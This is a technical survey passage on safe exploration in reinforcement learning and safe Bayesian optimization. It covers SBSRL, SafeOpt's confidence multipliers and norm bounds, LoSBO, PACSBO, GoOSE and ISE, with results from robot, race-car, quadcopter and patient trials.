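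SBSRL requires the total uncertainty along the planned route to exceed a threshold, rather than adding a bonus for exploration. If the policy with the highest predicted reward meets this requirement, the learner follows it. If no safe policy meets it, the learner has little left to discover and exploration ends. If the threshold is too high, the learner soon drops the requirement and no longer explores deliberately.

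Vignola and colleagues tested SBSRL with GPs on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart, with five random seeds each. SBSRL met the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the limit only to the GP's mean prediction violated it in both tasks. The two versions differed only in how they treated uncertainty, which is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty prevented the violations.

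On the pendulum, they also compared SBSRL with two versions of ActSafe, which explored for 3 and 5 episodes respectively without regard to reward. SBSRL reached a near-optimal policy sooner than either. The exploration requirement made little difference in SBSRL's first episode, because any sensible attempt at the task was informative then.

These runs are closer to the theory than those with neural networks, but the theorem doesn't cover them because the program used only 30 samples and drew a fresh next state at every step instead of following one fixed function through the episode. In a separate test, the version used in the proof, which has fixed functions, performed about as well and had no violations. A version that drew new functions after every episode had small violations on the cart.

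### The race car

SOOPER and SBSRL have both learned on the same kind of real car, a fast remote-controlled one that receives 60 commands a second. The car must reach a goal behind obstacles made of tires. Commands and position measurements arrive with a delay, so the current measurement alone does not determine what happens next. Vignola and colleagues therefore used the last five values of the car's seven state components and two control inputs, which gives an observation of 45 numbers.

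The cost of touching a tire depends on the car's kinetic energy, so a fast collision costs far more than a light touch. The SBSRL trial had a budget of 15, chosen to allow minor contact.

| Trial | Starting knowledge | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | policy trained in a physics simulator | 5 | reward roughly doubled, cost within budget |
| SOOPER | policy trained on 25,000 recorded transitions | 5 | reward improved, cost within budget |
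| SBSRL | model trained on 25,000 recorded transitions | 3 | reward improved, cost within budget |
| SBSRL, limit on the mean only | same as SBSRL | 3 | higher costs during training |

Each SBSRL run lasted 75 episodes. The trials show that a learner can improve on a real, fast machine without frequent hard collisions. Because the starting policies differed, the results can't establish whether SOOPER or SBSRL is better. The published costs are averages over three or five runs, so an individual run may have exceeded its budget. All the trials depended on a usable starting policy. For SBSRL, a safe policy drove the car to collect the 25,000 transitions before the algorithm made its first decision.

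All of these trials used ensembles. Vignola and colleagues state that their neural network version is a heuristic and that the GP theorems don't cover it. Their proof needs one sampled function that is close to the truth everywhere, and a set of five networks isn't guaranteed to include one. Five networks still kept the cost within budget on a simulated cart, and larger ensembles left a wider margin but earned slightly less reward. In other simulated tasks, again including a humanoid, SBSRL stayed within budget in all 25 runs per task and earned more reward than SOOPER.

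### Bounding the probability of an unsafe state

Instead of setting a budget on expected cost, two studies from 2026 limit the probability that the system ever enters an unsafe state.

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a barrier function. It assigns every state a number B that is never negative. B is at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state, and its expected rise in one step is at most c. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most

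(η + cT) / ν.

When c = 0, this is Ville's inequality again, with B in place of the gambler's wealth. If η = 0.1, ν = 1, c = 0.001 and T = 200, the system stays safe with at least 70% probability. Unlike a Lyapunov function, B doesn't have to fall at every step, so the method also works for systems that no policy can keep safe with certainty.

The algorithm fits B to recorded states labeled safe or unsafe. To find c, it estimates the expected value of B after each action as a weighted average of B over recorded next states, with the largest weights on records that began with a similar state and action. The formula is the same as for a GP's mean. A margin allows for estimation error and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many samples. When an action seems likely to lead to an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest action that a simple local model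 predicts to be safe.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated systems, of which these four show the range:

| System | State components | Violations during training | Guaranteed chance of staying safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 24 | 97.2% |
| Mountain car | 2 | 342 | 57.2% |
| Humanoid | 376 | 923 | 87.2% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 27 | 105,113 | 72.9% |

The method handles far more state components than any GP method described so far, and in five of the seven systems the final policy had no violations in testing. But the learner had thousands of violations in training, so it wasn't exploring safely. The guaranteed probabilities also need checking. The condition on c has to hold in every state, so the formula should take the largest value over all states, but the printed one takes the smallest. If the program also takes the smallest, the true guarantees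 are weaker than the reported ones.

Mestres and colleagues don't learn a model of the dynamics at all. They estimate from many simulated episodes how each change to the policy's parameters would affect reward and safety. Let V be the safety measure, with V ≤ 0 for a safe policy, and let g be its gradient. Each update ξ is the one closest to the direction of steepest improvement in reward that satisfies

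aV + g·ξ + (b/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where a and b are positive constants. With a = b = 1, a single parameter and a gradient of 1, a policy at V = −0.2 can move at most 0.18 toward the limit, and a policy at V = 0 can't move toward it at all.

Mestres and colleagues prove that a policy that starts out safe stays within the limit or close to it through K updates. The probability that this holds falls by a fixed amount with each update. How far the policy can exceed the limit depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes simulated per update. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, a sampling error of 0.1, gradient samples of size at most 1 in each parameter and a 0.01% chance of failure per update, the formula requires about 440 million episodes per update. They acknowledge that their experiments didn't meet this requirement.

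The theory covers a direct limit on the probability of an unsafe episode, but learning tended to stall under that limit because each episode counted only as safe or unsafe. The experiments therefore used a budget on expected cost that was strict enough to imply the probability limit. This holds exactly only without discounting. With 500-step episodes and a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the budget would permit a probability of failure about 30 times the intended limit.

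In simulation, the method taught a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, crawl and squat while keeping its body within set height limits. Standard training without a safety constraint led to far more violations of these limits. An ordinary penalty for unsafe behavior did about as well on the squatting task, but only with a well-chosen weight. The finished policies ran on the real humanoid and on a small Crazyflie drone, which avoided moving obstacles. The robots did not learn during these runs, so any violations during training happened in the simulator.

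## When the predictions are wrong

A certified policy can still violate the constraint if the confidence band misses the true function. SafeOpt's theorem guarantees that the chance of this is below δ, but only if the multiplier β is calculated from a correct bound B on the function's RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues reported in their 2024 study of SafeOpt's safety that every implementation they knew of set β by a rule of thumb instead. The quadcopter team fixed β at 2, *GoSafe* used 3, and a later version of *GoSafe* for larger problems used 4.

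### How often a multiplier of 2 fails

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band by itself. They generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of 10, and drew 10,000 data sets from each. Each data set contained 100 noisy measurements at random inputs. The GP had the correct kernel and noise level, so only the multiplier was wrong. For δ = 0.01, the proven multiplier was at least 13. With β = 2, the true function left the band somewhere in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function.

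The number of failures varied widely around this average from one function to another. The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average. That maximum occurs only if the band fails every time for some functions and never for the rest, so the actual failures must have been heavily concentrated in some of the functions. For an engineer working with a single function, a multiplier of 2 may work perfectly or fail almost every time.

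A gap in the band does no harm unless the learner tries a setting there. In a second test, the team therefore ran SafeOpt itself on a single function, starting from random safe settings and using a valid Lipschitz constant. They made 10,000 runs with each of three multipliers:

| Multiplier | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated with B = 2.5 (too low) | 1,338 |
| Calculated with B = 10 (correct) | 0 |

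For δ = 0.01, the theorem allows about 100 runs with a violation. The team chose this function because it caused many violations. Averaged over 100 functions, the share of runs with a violation was 3.95% with β = 2 and 0.86% with B = 2.5. But the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most δ for every function that meets its assumptions, so one such function with a higher rate shows that a multiplier doesn't meet the guarantee. If the noise was the same in all these runs, the multiplier calculated with B = 2.5 was at least 5.5, which is higher than any of the rules of thumb. Violations still occurred in 13% of the runs on this function.

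The quadcopter and other machines ran without recorded violations, which is compatible with these results because a low multiplier β works on many functions. Those runs don't show that it will work on the next machine. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as people run it in practice, behaves cautiously but does not enforce a hard safety constraint. An engineer also can't adjust β until the violations stop, because each violation would happen on the real machine.

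### Why engineers cannot supply the norm bound

Calculating β properly requires B, an upper bound on the RKHS norm, which is also hard to determine. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that would let an engineer derive such a bound from knowledge of a machine.

One formula for the norm, for kernels such as the squared exponential, splits the function into waves and adds up their squared heights, with far larger weights for shorter waves. A wave two length scales long contributes roughly 12 times as much to the norm as a very long wave of the same height, and a wave one length scale long contributes about 19,000 times as much. A ripple too small to notice in noisy measurements can therefore dominate the norm. Engineers may know that a controller's performance changes gradually with its settings, but they hardly ever know the height of such small ripples.

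Other formulas require the function's exact values at a finite number of inputs. In general, they give only lower bounds, because the function could always vary more between those inputs.

Choosing a very large B to be safe doesn't work well either. Without a sense of which values are realistic, nobody can tell whether a given B is cautious. If B is far too large, the learner may be unable to start. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the algorithm cannot certify any setting when B is five times the true norm.

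Fiedler and colleagues suggest that the problem received little attention because many other kernel methods need the norm to be finite only for their theory, and their algorithms never use its value. SafeOpt, by contrast, needs a numerical bound on the norm before the first trial. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a summary for control engineers, states that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of an algorithm that relies on such a bound.

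### A length scale that is too long

A norm bound B is valid only for a particular kernel. Suppose the true length scale in the one-flight example is 1, the norm bound is 2, and the true score at x = 0 is 1.5. With the proven multiplier of 5.7, the learner certifies settings up to x = 0.24. If the engineer enters a length scale of 4 by mistake, the same calculation certifies settings up to about x = 0.95. But a function with norm 2 under the correct kernel can score 1.5 at x = 0 and about −0.06 at x = 0.95, below the threshold of 0. The learner would certify this unsafe setting even though β was calculated correctly.

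The mistake can also mean that the function lies outside the kernel's space, as with the bump half as wide as the kernel, and then no value of B is valid.

Fiedler and colleagues tested this error with Matérn kernels. When the GP's length scale was four times too long, the algorithm violated constraints even though it calculated β from the true norm. A length scale one-fifth of the true value mainly made the search less effective. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions built from a rougher Matérn kernel made almost no difference to performance as long as the length scale was right. The team therefore suspects that the length scale matters more than the type of kernel.

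Many users refit the length scale as data arrive, but the guarantees described so far assume a fixed kernel, and theory for refitted kernels is only slowly emerging. Refitting is also especially risky for a safe learner, because all its data come from the safe region. Tokmak and colleagues point out that functions are often least smooth in unsafe regions. In their example, a system multiplies its distance from the target by a factor a at every step. If it starts at a distance of 1, then after 100,000 steps the distance is about 0.00005 for a = 0.9999 and about 22,000 for a = 1.0001. Data from stable settings alone can therefore make the function look much smoother than it is.

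### LoSBO: safety without the GP

Fiedler and colleagues responded by removing the GP from the safety decision. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. After a trial at xₜ with measured score yₜ, it adds to the safe set every setting x for which

yₜ − E − L · d(xₜ, x) ≥ h.

The proof is short. The starting settings are safe by assumption. The measurement is at most E too high, so the true score f(xₜ) is at least yₜ − E. The score can fall by at most L · d(xₜ, x) between xₜ and x. Therefore

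f(x) ≥ f(xₜ) − L · d(xₜ, x) ≥ yₜ − E − L · d(xₜ, x) ≥ h,

and every setting that enters the safe set is safe.

This guarantee has no failure probability, so every trial is safe if L and E are correct. The algorithm still uses the GP to choose which safe setting to try next, so a bad kernel or multiplier can waste trials but cannot cause a violation. An engineer can even change β during a run without losing the guarantee.

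In the one-flight example, the measured score is 1.5, L = 2 and E = 0.3, so LoSBO certifies settings up to (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6. SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule reached 0.46 with the same L because it started from the GP's lower bound of 0.92 instead of 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2.

The limit E has to hold for every measurement, but normally distributed noise is unbounded. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a single measurement has about a 0.13% chance of being more than 0.3 too high. Over 100 trials, the chance of at least one such error is about 13%, though it would not necessarily cause a violation. Raising E to 0.5 makes an error above the limit extremely unlikely and shortens the first step only from 0.6 to 0.5.

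An engineer may also want a larger E to avoid unnecessary emergency stops. If E is exactly the largest possible error, LoSBO can certify a setting whose true score is right at the threshold h, and a measurement there may fall below h and trigger a stop. Doubling E keeps the true score of every newly certified setting at least one maximum error above h, so measurements there never fall below h. The team used this doubled value in its experiments.

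There is no proof that LoSBO explores well. SafeOpt's proof relies on better GP estimates enlarging the safe set, which they don't do in LoSBO. The team suspects that LoSBO gets stuck on some unusual functions, but found none in its tests. LoSBO also performed better in those tests than SafeOpt with a proven multiplier.

Each trial certifies all settings within some distance of it as safe, so the safe set is a collection of overlapping balls. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches each ball with a standard optimizer and so needs no grid. The team tested it on functions of up to ten variables. In all these experiments, they found L by measuring the steepest slope of the test function itself on a fine grid. The results therefore show how LoSBO performs with a good L, but not whether engineers could supply one.

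### Estimating the norm from data

Another approach keeps B but estimates it during the run. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, start with a neural network that guesses the norm from the measurements so far. The algorithm then draws many random functions that fit the measurements up to noise, and calculates their norms. The estimate of B has to be at least the average of these norms plus a margin,

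w = (largest possible norm − smallest possible norm) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2q)),

where q is the number of functions drawn. With 5,000 functions, δ = 0.1 and norms that can differ by at most 10, the margin is 0.17. It covers the chance that the average of the sample is lower than the average over all such functions. The estimates become tighter as data accumulate. In an example with a true norm of 1, the required value of B was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

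The calculation assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the true function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can be false, especially when the true norm is very large, there are few measurements, and the program draws its random functions from too narrow a range. They also leave proving that the whole algorithm is safe for future work. The algorithm tuned a real pendulum without a failure, but in only 15 trials.

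The 2025 paper supplied a safety proof under a different assumption, namely that the true norm behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the sampled norms. The algorithm sorts m sampled norms, discards the r largest and takes the largest one left as B. It may discard r norms if

Σᵢ₌₀ʳ C(m, i) γⁱ (1 − γ)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≤ κ,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. Here γ is the allowed chance that the true norm exceeds B, and κ is the allowed chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. With the values used in the experiments (m = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01), the algorithm may discard just under 80 norms. The true norm is then unlikely to exceed a value that more than 900 of the 1,000 draws stay below.

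The theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − κ, that all trials are safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). With the experimental settings, this bound is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, which is weak for a machine that must never fail. According to the proof, the algorithm keeps the smallest estimate of B found so far, so one estimate that is too low affects all later rounds.

The estimates were too low for only 2 of 200 test functions, fewer than the theorem allows. But the team built those functions in much the same way as the sampled ones, so the central assumption was close to true. In a more independent test, the algorithm completed 30 trials on a real pendulum without a violation.

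Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption treats the machine's one fixed function as a random draw. So the guarantee is again an average over functions, and the coverage test with β = 2 shows how much individual functions can differ from such an average.

### Sampling whole functions

The method that Tokmak and colleagues published in April 2026 does without a norm altogether and uses the highest and lowest values of the sampled functions as the band. With N candidate settings and k unknown functions, counting both reward and constraints, it has to set 2Nk limits. The number of draws m must satisfy the same kind of inequality as before, but now the sum runs up to 2Nk − 1:

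Σᵢ C(m, i) νⁱ (1 − ν)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≤ κ,

where ν is the allowed chance that a true function leaves the band. For 1,000 settings, one reward, one constraint and κ = 0.01, this requires about 41,000 draws if ν = 0.1 and about 415,000 if ν = 0.01. A refined version counts only the draws that determine the edges of the band, which can give a tighter result. The theorem applies to each round separately, so a guarantee for a whole run needs a further step, such as dividing ν among the rounds.

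The user chooses a set of building blocks, and the program combines them with random weights, then changes the weights as little as possible to make each function fit the measurements. The building blocks can contain jumps, which a Lipschitz constant rules out, so the method is attractive for machines whose behavior changes abruptly. But the band will miss a sudden drop that none of the sampled functions contains. The guarantee depends on the true function coming from the same distribution as the samples. Tokmak and colleagues describe their way of fitting the samples to the data as a modeling choice, and the result in general differs from the exact Bayesian answer.

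### Is a Lipschitz constant any easier to know?

In the *PACSBO* paper, Tokmak and colleagues object that LoSBO replaces one unknown number with two, because engineers usually know neither the Lipschitz constant nor the largest measurement error. They add that estimating the constant is about as hard as estimating an RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues agree that estimating the Lipschitz constant from trials is unsuitable, since those trials would already have to be safe.

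Fiedler and colleagues reply that a Lipschitz constant has a meaning that engineers can discuss. It is the steepest slope of the score, or how sensitive the machine is to a change in its settings. An engineer can derive a limit on it from physical knowledge or, they suggest, from a detailed simulation. A limit that is too high slows exploration, but they consider this unavoidable with any numerical assumption made in advance.

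The mathematics supports part of this reply. With the squared exponential kernel, a bound B on the function's norm and the length scale ℓ give a valid Lipschitz constant, B/ℓ. A Lipschitz constant does not give a bound on the norm, because a tiny ripple can make the norm enormous while barely changing the slope. LoSBO therefore requires less knowledge about the function than SafeOpt with a proven multiplier, although it adds the strict limit on measurement errors.

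An engineer may understand what L means but not know its value, because a simulation that is wrong about the machine can also be wrong about the steepest slope of its safety score. Even the correct value may be useless near the edge of stability. In the system that multiplies its distance by a, the final distance rises by about 22,000 as a increases by 0.0002, so L is at least 110 million. If the measured score were 1 above the threshold, LoSBO could not change a by even a hundred-millionth. The method suits machines whose safety score declines gradually toward the threshold. Fiedler and colleagues leave the engineer to judge whether a given machine is of this kind.

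### Machines that change during learning

All these proofs assume the true function is unknown but fixed. Yet Fiedler and colleagues mention that every tuning trial causes wear, so the trials gradually change the function.

More data can make this worse. Suppose the quadcopter flies with x = 0 a hundred times while a worn motor lowers the true score by 0.002 per flight, from 1.5 to 1.3. The GP's mean is close to the average of the measurements, about 1.4. After a hundred flights, the proven margin βσ is only 0.06, so the bottom of the GP's band is 1.34, above the true score. The band does not widen to reflect this error, because σ does not depend on the measured scores.

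LoSBO has the same weakness, since it never removes a setting from the safe set. If the score can drop by at most w per trial, a simple correction is to subtract w for each trial since the measurement:

yₜ − E − L · d(xₜ, x) − w · (trials since t) ≥ h.

With w = 0.01 and the earlier values, the measurement at x = 0 initially certifies settings up to 0.6. After 100 more trials it certifies settings only up to 0.1, and after 120 it no longer certifies even x = 0. The learner therefore has to repeat old trials regularly to keep its certificates valid, and the engineer has to know w. No realistic w is large enough to cover a sudden change, such as a cracked rotor.

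### Harm that the score does not measure

A policy can also be harmful even when its certificate is correct, because the theorems guarantee only that f(x) ≥ h. If f is the quadcopter's distance from the walls, the guarantee doesn't cover hitting a person who walks into the room or overheating a motor.

Several trials on real machines and patients used a proxy for the harm, such as overall performance in the first quadcopter flights or pulse energy at SwissFEL. The brain stimulation trial relied on patients' own ratings, so harm they could not feel would not have counted.

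A better optimizer can make a gap in the safety score more dangerous. If a quadcopter is rewarded for reaching its target quickly, and the safety score measures only distance from the walls, the learner will favor settings that drive the motors hard. Every flight may pass the safety test by a wide margin while the motors get hotter.

A faulty sensor has a similar effect. If it always overstates the distance to the wall by 0.2 meters, the GP becomes more and more certain of that wrong distance, because it assumes that errors average out to zero. LoSBO's safety guarantee still holds as long as the constant error and the noise together stay below E, since its proof limits only the size of the error.

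If the constraints leave out a known harm, such as motor overheating, designers can add another constraint with its own measurement. This works only for harms that someone has anticipated and found a way to measure.

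## What safety costs in exploration speed

Trying only certified settings can hold a learner back in three ways. It may need more trials, because it spends some of them on enlarging the safe set. It may finish with a worse setting, because it cannot safely reach the best one. Or it may be unable to explore at all, because it cannot certify any setting beyond the one it was given. A better rule for choosing trials reduces only the first of these problems.

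### Reading SafeOpt's bound

SafeOpt's bound on the number of trials, t*, grows in proportion to β², γ, 1/ε² and the number of reachable candidates plus one. For β = 2, γ = 10, 100 reachable candidates, ε = 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the constant C is 1.73, and

t* ≈ 1.73 × 2² × 10 × 101 / 0.1² ≈ 700,000.

Sui and colleagues ran their simulated test for 100 rounds and the film test for 300. Halving ε would raise t* to 2.8 million. Halving the grid spacing for two parameters would have the same effect because it quadruples the number of candidates, even though the function stays the same.

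700,000 is also too low for a guarantee, because the theorem requires a larger multiplier than β = 2. With B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the determinant form of the multiplier is about 7.4, which raises t* to 9.6 million. The multiplier specified in the theorem raises it to about 23 trillion. Even γ = 10 is optimistic, since repeating a single setting 700,000 times already gives an information gain of 9.

The bound is loose, as a simple count shows. With β still at 2 and a kernel variance of 1, sixteen trials of one setting reduce its standard deviation to at most 0.025 and its interval to a width of at most 0.1, regardless of measurements elsewhere. SafeOpt always tries the setting with the widest interval among the expanders and possible maximizers, so it never tries a setting a seventeenth time until all of those intervals are at most 0.1 wide. With 100 reachable settings, it needs only about 1,600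 trials to reach the same accuracy.

The proof gives a much larger number because it adds about 6,900 trials for every candidate that joins the safe set, as if earlier measurements no longer counted. The number actually needed is below 1,600 because the settings are similar, so one trial narrows many intervals. An engineer may also be satisfied long before every relevant interval is narrow. The bound proves that exploration ends, but it is too loose to help plan the number of flights.

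### When the learner cannot start

Fiedler and colleagues measured starting, violations and performance in one set of simulations. They ran every algorithm 10,000 times, with 20 trials per run, on each of 100 functions with a true norm of 10. Performance is the true score of the setting the model predicts is best, on a scale where the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

| Rule for certifying settings | Runs unable to start | Runs with a violation | Final performance |
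|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (twice the correct one) | 68.34% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 90.90% |

With the correct norm bound, SafeOpt violated no constraints, but it could not start in almost a third of the runs. Doubling the bound as a precaution would have more than doubled that share without improving safety.

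The safety margins probably explain most of the pattern. After one trial, the GP's standard deviation at the starting setting is about 0.1. SafeOpt with β = 2 subtracts a margin of 0.2 from the predicted score, but with the correct norm bound it subtracts more than 1, and with twice that bound more than 2. The starting setting has to beat the threshold by at least this margin before the learner can certify a neighbor. Repeating the first trial shrinks the margin but uses up some of the 20 trials.

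LoSBO, which certifies settings without the GP, subtracts only a fixed allowance for measurement error, 0.02 in the team's standard setup. It had no violations and performed best. In this test, safety itself reduced performance little, and most of SafeOpt's loss came from its cautious way of proving safety. However, both algorithms had a valid Lipschitz constant, and LoSBO also relied on a strict limit on the measurement error.

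SafeOpt scored 76.69% even though it could not start in two thirds of the runs, because the starting settings were often already good. The team drew each starting setting from the safe interval around the function's maximum, so the table does not cover cases where unsafe settings separate the start from the optimum. The figure for β = 2 also includes runs with a violation, which on a real machine might have ended in a crash. Fiedler and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare the performance of a fixed multiplier with that of a proven one, because the two solve different problems.

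### Lowering the multiplier during a run

A learner can also start with a cautious multiplier and lower it only when it gets stuck. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* on a simulated ground robot that had to reach a goal among craters and other hazards. The robot tried to move 0.5 units at a time, but each move had a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in each direction.

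S.S. Explorer uses a GP to predict how dangerous each place is. Before a move, it checks the whole spread of places where the robot might end up, not only the intended one. In the adaptive version, β falls by 1% each time the robot finds no new place to explore, down to a minimum of 1.45. At that value, a place that barely passes has about a 7% chance of being unsafe under the GP, compared with 2% at β = 2.

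They ran each version 425 times across eight maps, along with a baseline that planned as if every move would go as intended:

| Method | Reached the goal | Violated the constraint | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% | 8.4% |
| Baseline, falling β | 48.2% | 51.3% | 0.5% |
| S.S. Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| S.S. Explorer, falling β | 88.5% | 9.9% | 1.7% |

Lowering β almost eliminated the runs in which the robot got stuck. The share of successful runs rose by 18 percentage points and the share with a violation rose by 3, so about one in seven of the runs that no longer got stuck ended in a violation. Whether this is a good tradeoff depends on how much harm a violation does. It might be acceptable for a warehouse robot that sometimes bumps into a shelf, but not for a rover that no one can repair.

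The larger difference in the table comes from the model. Accounting for random moves both raised the success rate and cut the violations by more than 40 percentage points. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining violations and failures mainly to poorly chosen GP parameters.

A second test shows that assuming too much randomness can reduce the success rate. A simulated robot arm had to cross a table by pushing past objects of unknown weight without tipping them too far. Over 55 runs with a lower assumed variance, it succeeded in 45 and tipped an object too far in 2. With a slightly higher assumed variance, it never tipped an object too far but succeeded in only 42.

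### Expanding first and optimizing later

StageOpt first enlarges the safe set, then looks for the best setting. In simulations by Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, the first stage ended when the safe set had not grown for ten trials, or after 80 trials at most.

StageOpt's gain over SafeOpt comes from its second stage, where it picks the setting with the highest plausible score and so reaches good settings sooner. SafeOpt instead picks the most uncertain of the possible maximizers, which may have a mediocre predicted score. The published curves show StageOpt ahead by different amounts in different tests, so no single percentage summarizes its lead.

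The worst-case theory shows no gain for StageOpt over SafeOpt. The bound for StageOpt's first stage has the same form as SafeOpt's t*, including the number of reachable candidates, and the second stage adds its own bound.

The simulations also included a standard optimizer that limits the chance of a violation separately at each trial. To keep the chance of any violation over 100 trials to at most 10%, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues had to set the limit at 0.1% per trial. This limit was so strict that the optimizer failed to find the best setting.

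StageOpt also helped choose spinal stimulation for a patient paralyzed in all four limbs, in 564 trials over ten weeks. The algorithm chose which of 32 electrodes to activate, and the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths. The algorithm tried no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, but its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice only after about 400.

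The patient therefore spent most of the ten weeks on trials that mapped the safe region. If the best pattern had been close to the starting one, much of that mapping would have been unnecessary. The study had one patient and did not compare the method with another algorithm, so it shows that the method is practical but does not measure how many trials it saves.

### Exploring only toward a goal

A rover driving to a hill in the north does not need data on whether the terrain to the south is safe. SafeOpt, StageOpt and SafeMDP would explore both directions, because they are designed to learn the entire reachable set. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) proposed GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), which enlarges the safe set only where a task requires it.

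GoOSE works as an add-on to an ordinary algorithm that ignores safety. It maintains two sets. The first is the usual safe set, based on lower confidence bounds. The second contains everything that could still turn out to be safe, based on upper bounds. Each round then proceeds as follows:

1. The ordinary algorithm proposes a target from the second set.
2. If the target is already certified, the learner tries it.
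3. If not, GoOSE measures certified points that could help to certify the target, or points on the way to it.
4. It continues until it can certify the target or can rule out ever doing so with accuracy ε. In the second case it removes the target, and the ordinary algorithm proposes another.

A priority rule ranks uncertified points by how much they matter for the target, for example favoring those on the shortest route that might still be safe. Safety does not depend on this rule, so a poor rule only wastes measurements. If every point has the same priority, GoOSE explores the same way as SafeMDP.

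Turchetta and colleagues compared the two algorithms on 800 randomly generated grid worlds, where the learner had to find a safe path to a goal. GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP. They then used 64 pairs of start and goal on maps of Mars, with grids of 100 to 150 cells per side. Here they also tested SEO, an earlier goal-directed method that does not guarantee finding a path even if one exists. These are the results as percentages of SafeMDP's:

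| Quantity | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements before the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per round | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needs the fewest measurements, but SEO's exploration route required far less travel, which could matter more to a rover with limited power. Turchetta and colleagues note that GoOSE's priority rule could also account for distance from the rover.

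The saving on Mars also depends on data from outside the run. The team tuned the GP for each map with 1,000 noisy height measurements at random locations, which could come from satellite images on a real mission. They also used a fixed multiplier instead of the one from the proof.

GoOSE can also make an ordinary optimizer safe. Combined with GP-UCB, it found good settings of random functions faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt, especially with two parameters, where the safe set has a longer boundary and more of that boundary is irrelevant. Its worst-case bound is still almost identical to SafeOpt's, because an optimizer could propose targets in every direction and force GoOSE to explore the whole reachable set. GoOSE saves the most exploration when the goal is fixed and lies in one direction. SBSRL saves trials in a related way, by adding exploration only when performing the task would not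 provide enough information.

### Choosing trials by what they reveal about safety

SafeOpt uses the width of an interval as a stand-in for how useful a trial would be. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, instead calculate how much a trial would reveal about whether other settings are safe. If p is the GP's probability that a setting z is unsafe, the uncertainty about its safety is the entropy

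H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H(z), the entropy of whether setting z is safe, is 0.69 when safe and unsafe are equally likely, and close to zero when the GP is almost certain either way. ISE considers every pair of a certified setting x and any setting z. It calculates how much a measurement at x would reduce H(z) on average, and tries the x from the pair with the largest reduction. An approximation to H makes this average easy to compute.

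In the example with one flight at x = 0, another flight there would reduce the uncertainty about z = 1.5 by only 0.0002, because the score at 0 is already well known and is only weakly related to the score at 1.5. A flight at x = 0.5 would reduce it by 0.17. SafeOpt would also choose x = 0.5 over x = 0, because the interval there is wider. But suppose the sensor is ten times as noisy at 0.5 as at 0. The expected reduction from a flight at 0.5 falls to 0.03, but SafeOpt would still choose it because the interval is as wide as before. ISE accounts for the noise and may choose a less noisy setting.

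The measured results match this difference. On 100 random functions of two variables, ISE expanded the safe set at least as fast as StageOpt, whichever Lipschitz constant StageOpt used, and about as fast as the expander test from the quadcopter work. On a simulated cart with a pole, ISE and StageOpt were about equal. ISE was clearly ahead in nine and ten dimensions, when one half of the space was noisier than the other.

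ISE has the practical advantage of having no Lipschitz constant to tune. When Bottero and colleagues set StageOpt's constant too low, the algorithm treated almost every setting as an expander and wasted trials far from the edge of the safe set. When they set it too high, StageOpt found no expanders once the predicted scores came close to the threshold. All these tests used β = 2 to certify settings, so the wrong constants affected exploration speed but not the certificates.

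*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) added a second criterion, which measures how much a trial would reveal about the value of the best safe setting. The combined method, ISE-BO, was about as fast as SafeOpt on random functions and on a simulated pendulum attached to a rotating arm. It was again faster than SafeOpt when the noise varied across the space.

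The pendulum test also included an optimizer without any safety constraint. The best safe setting happened to be the best overall, so all the methods had the same optimum, and the unconstrained one reached it in the fewest trials. Because safety did not lower the final score, the comparison isolates the extra trials that safety required. The results are again shown as curves, without a single figure for the difference.

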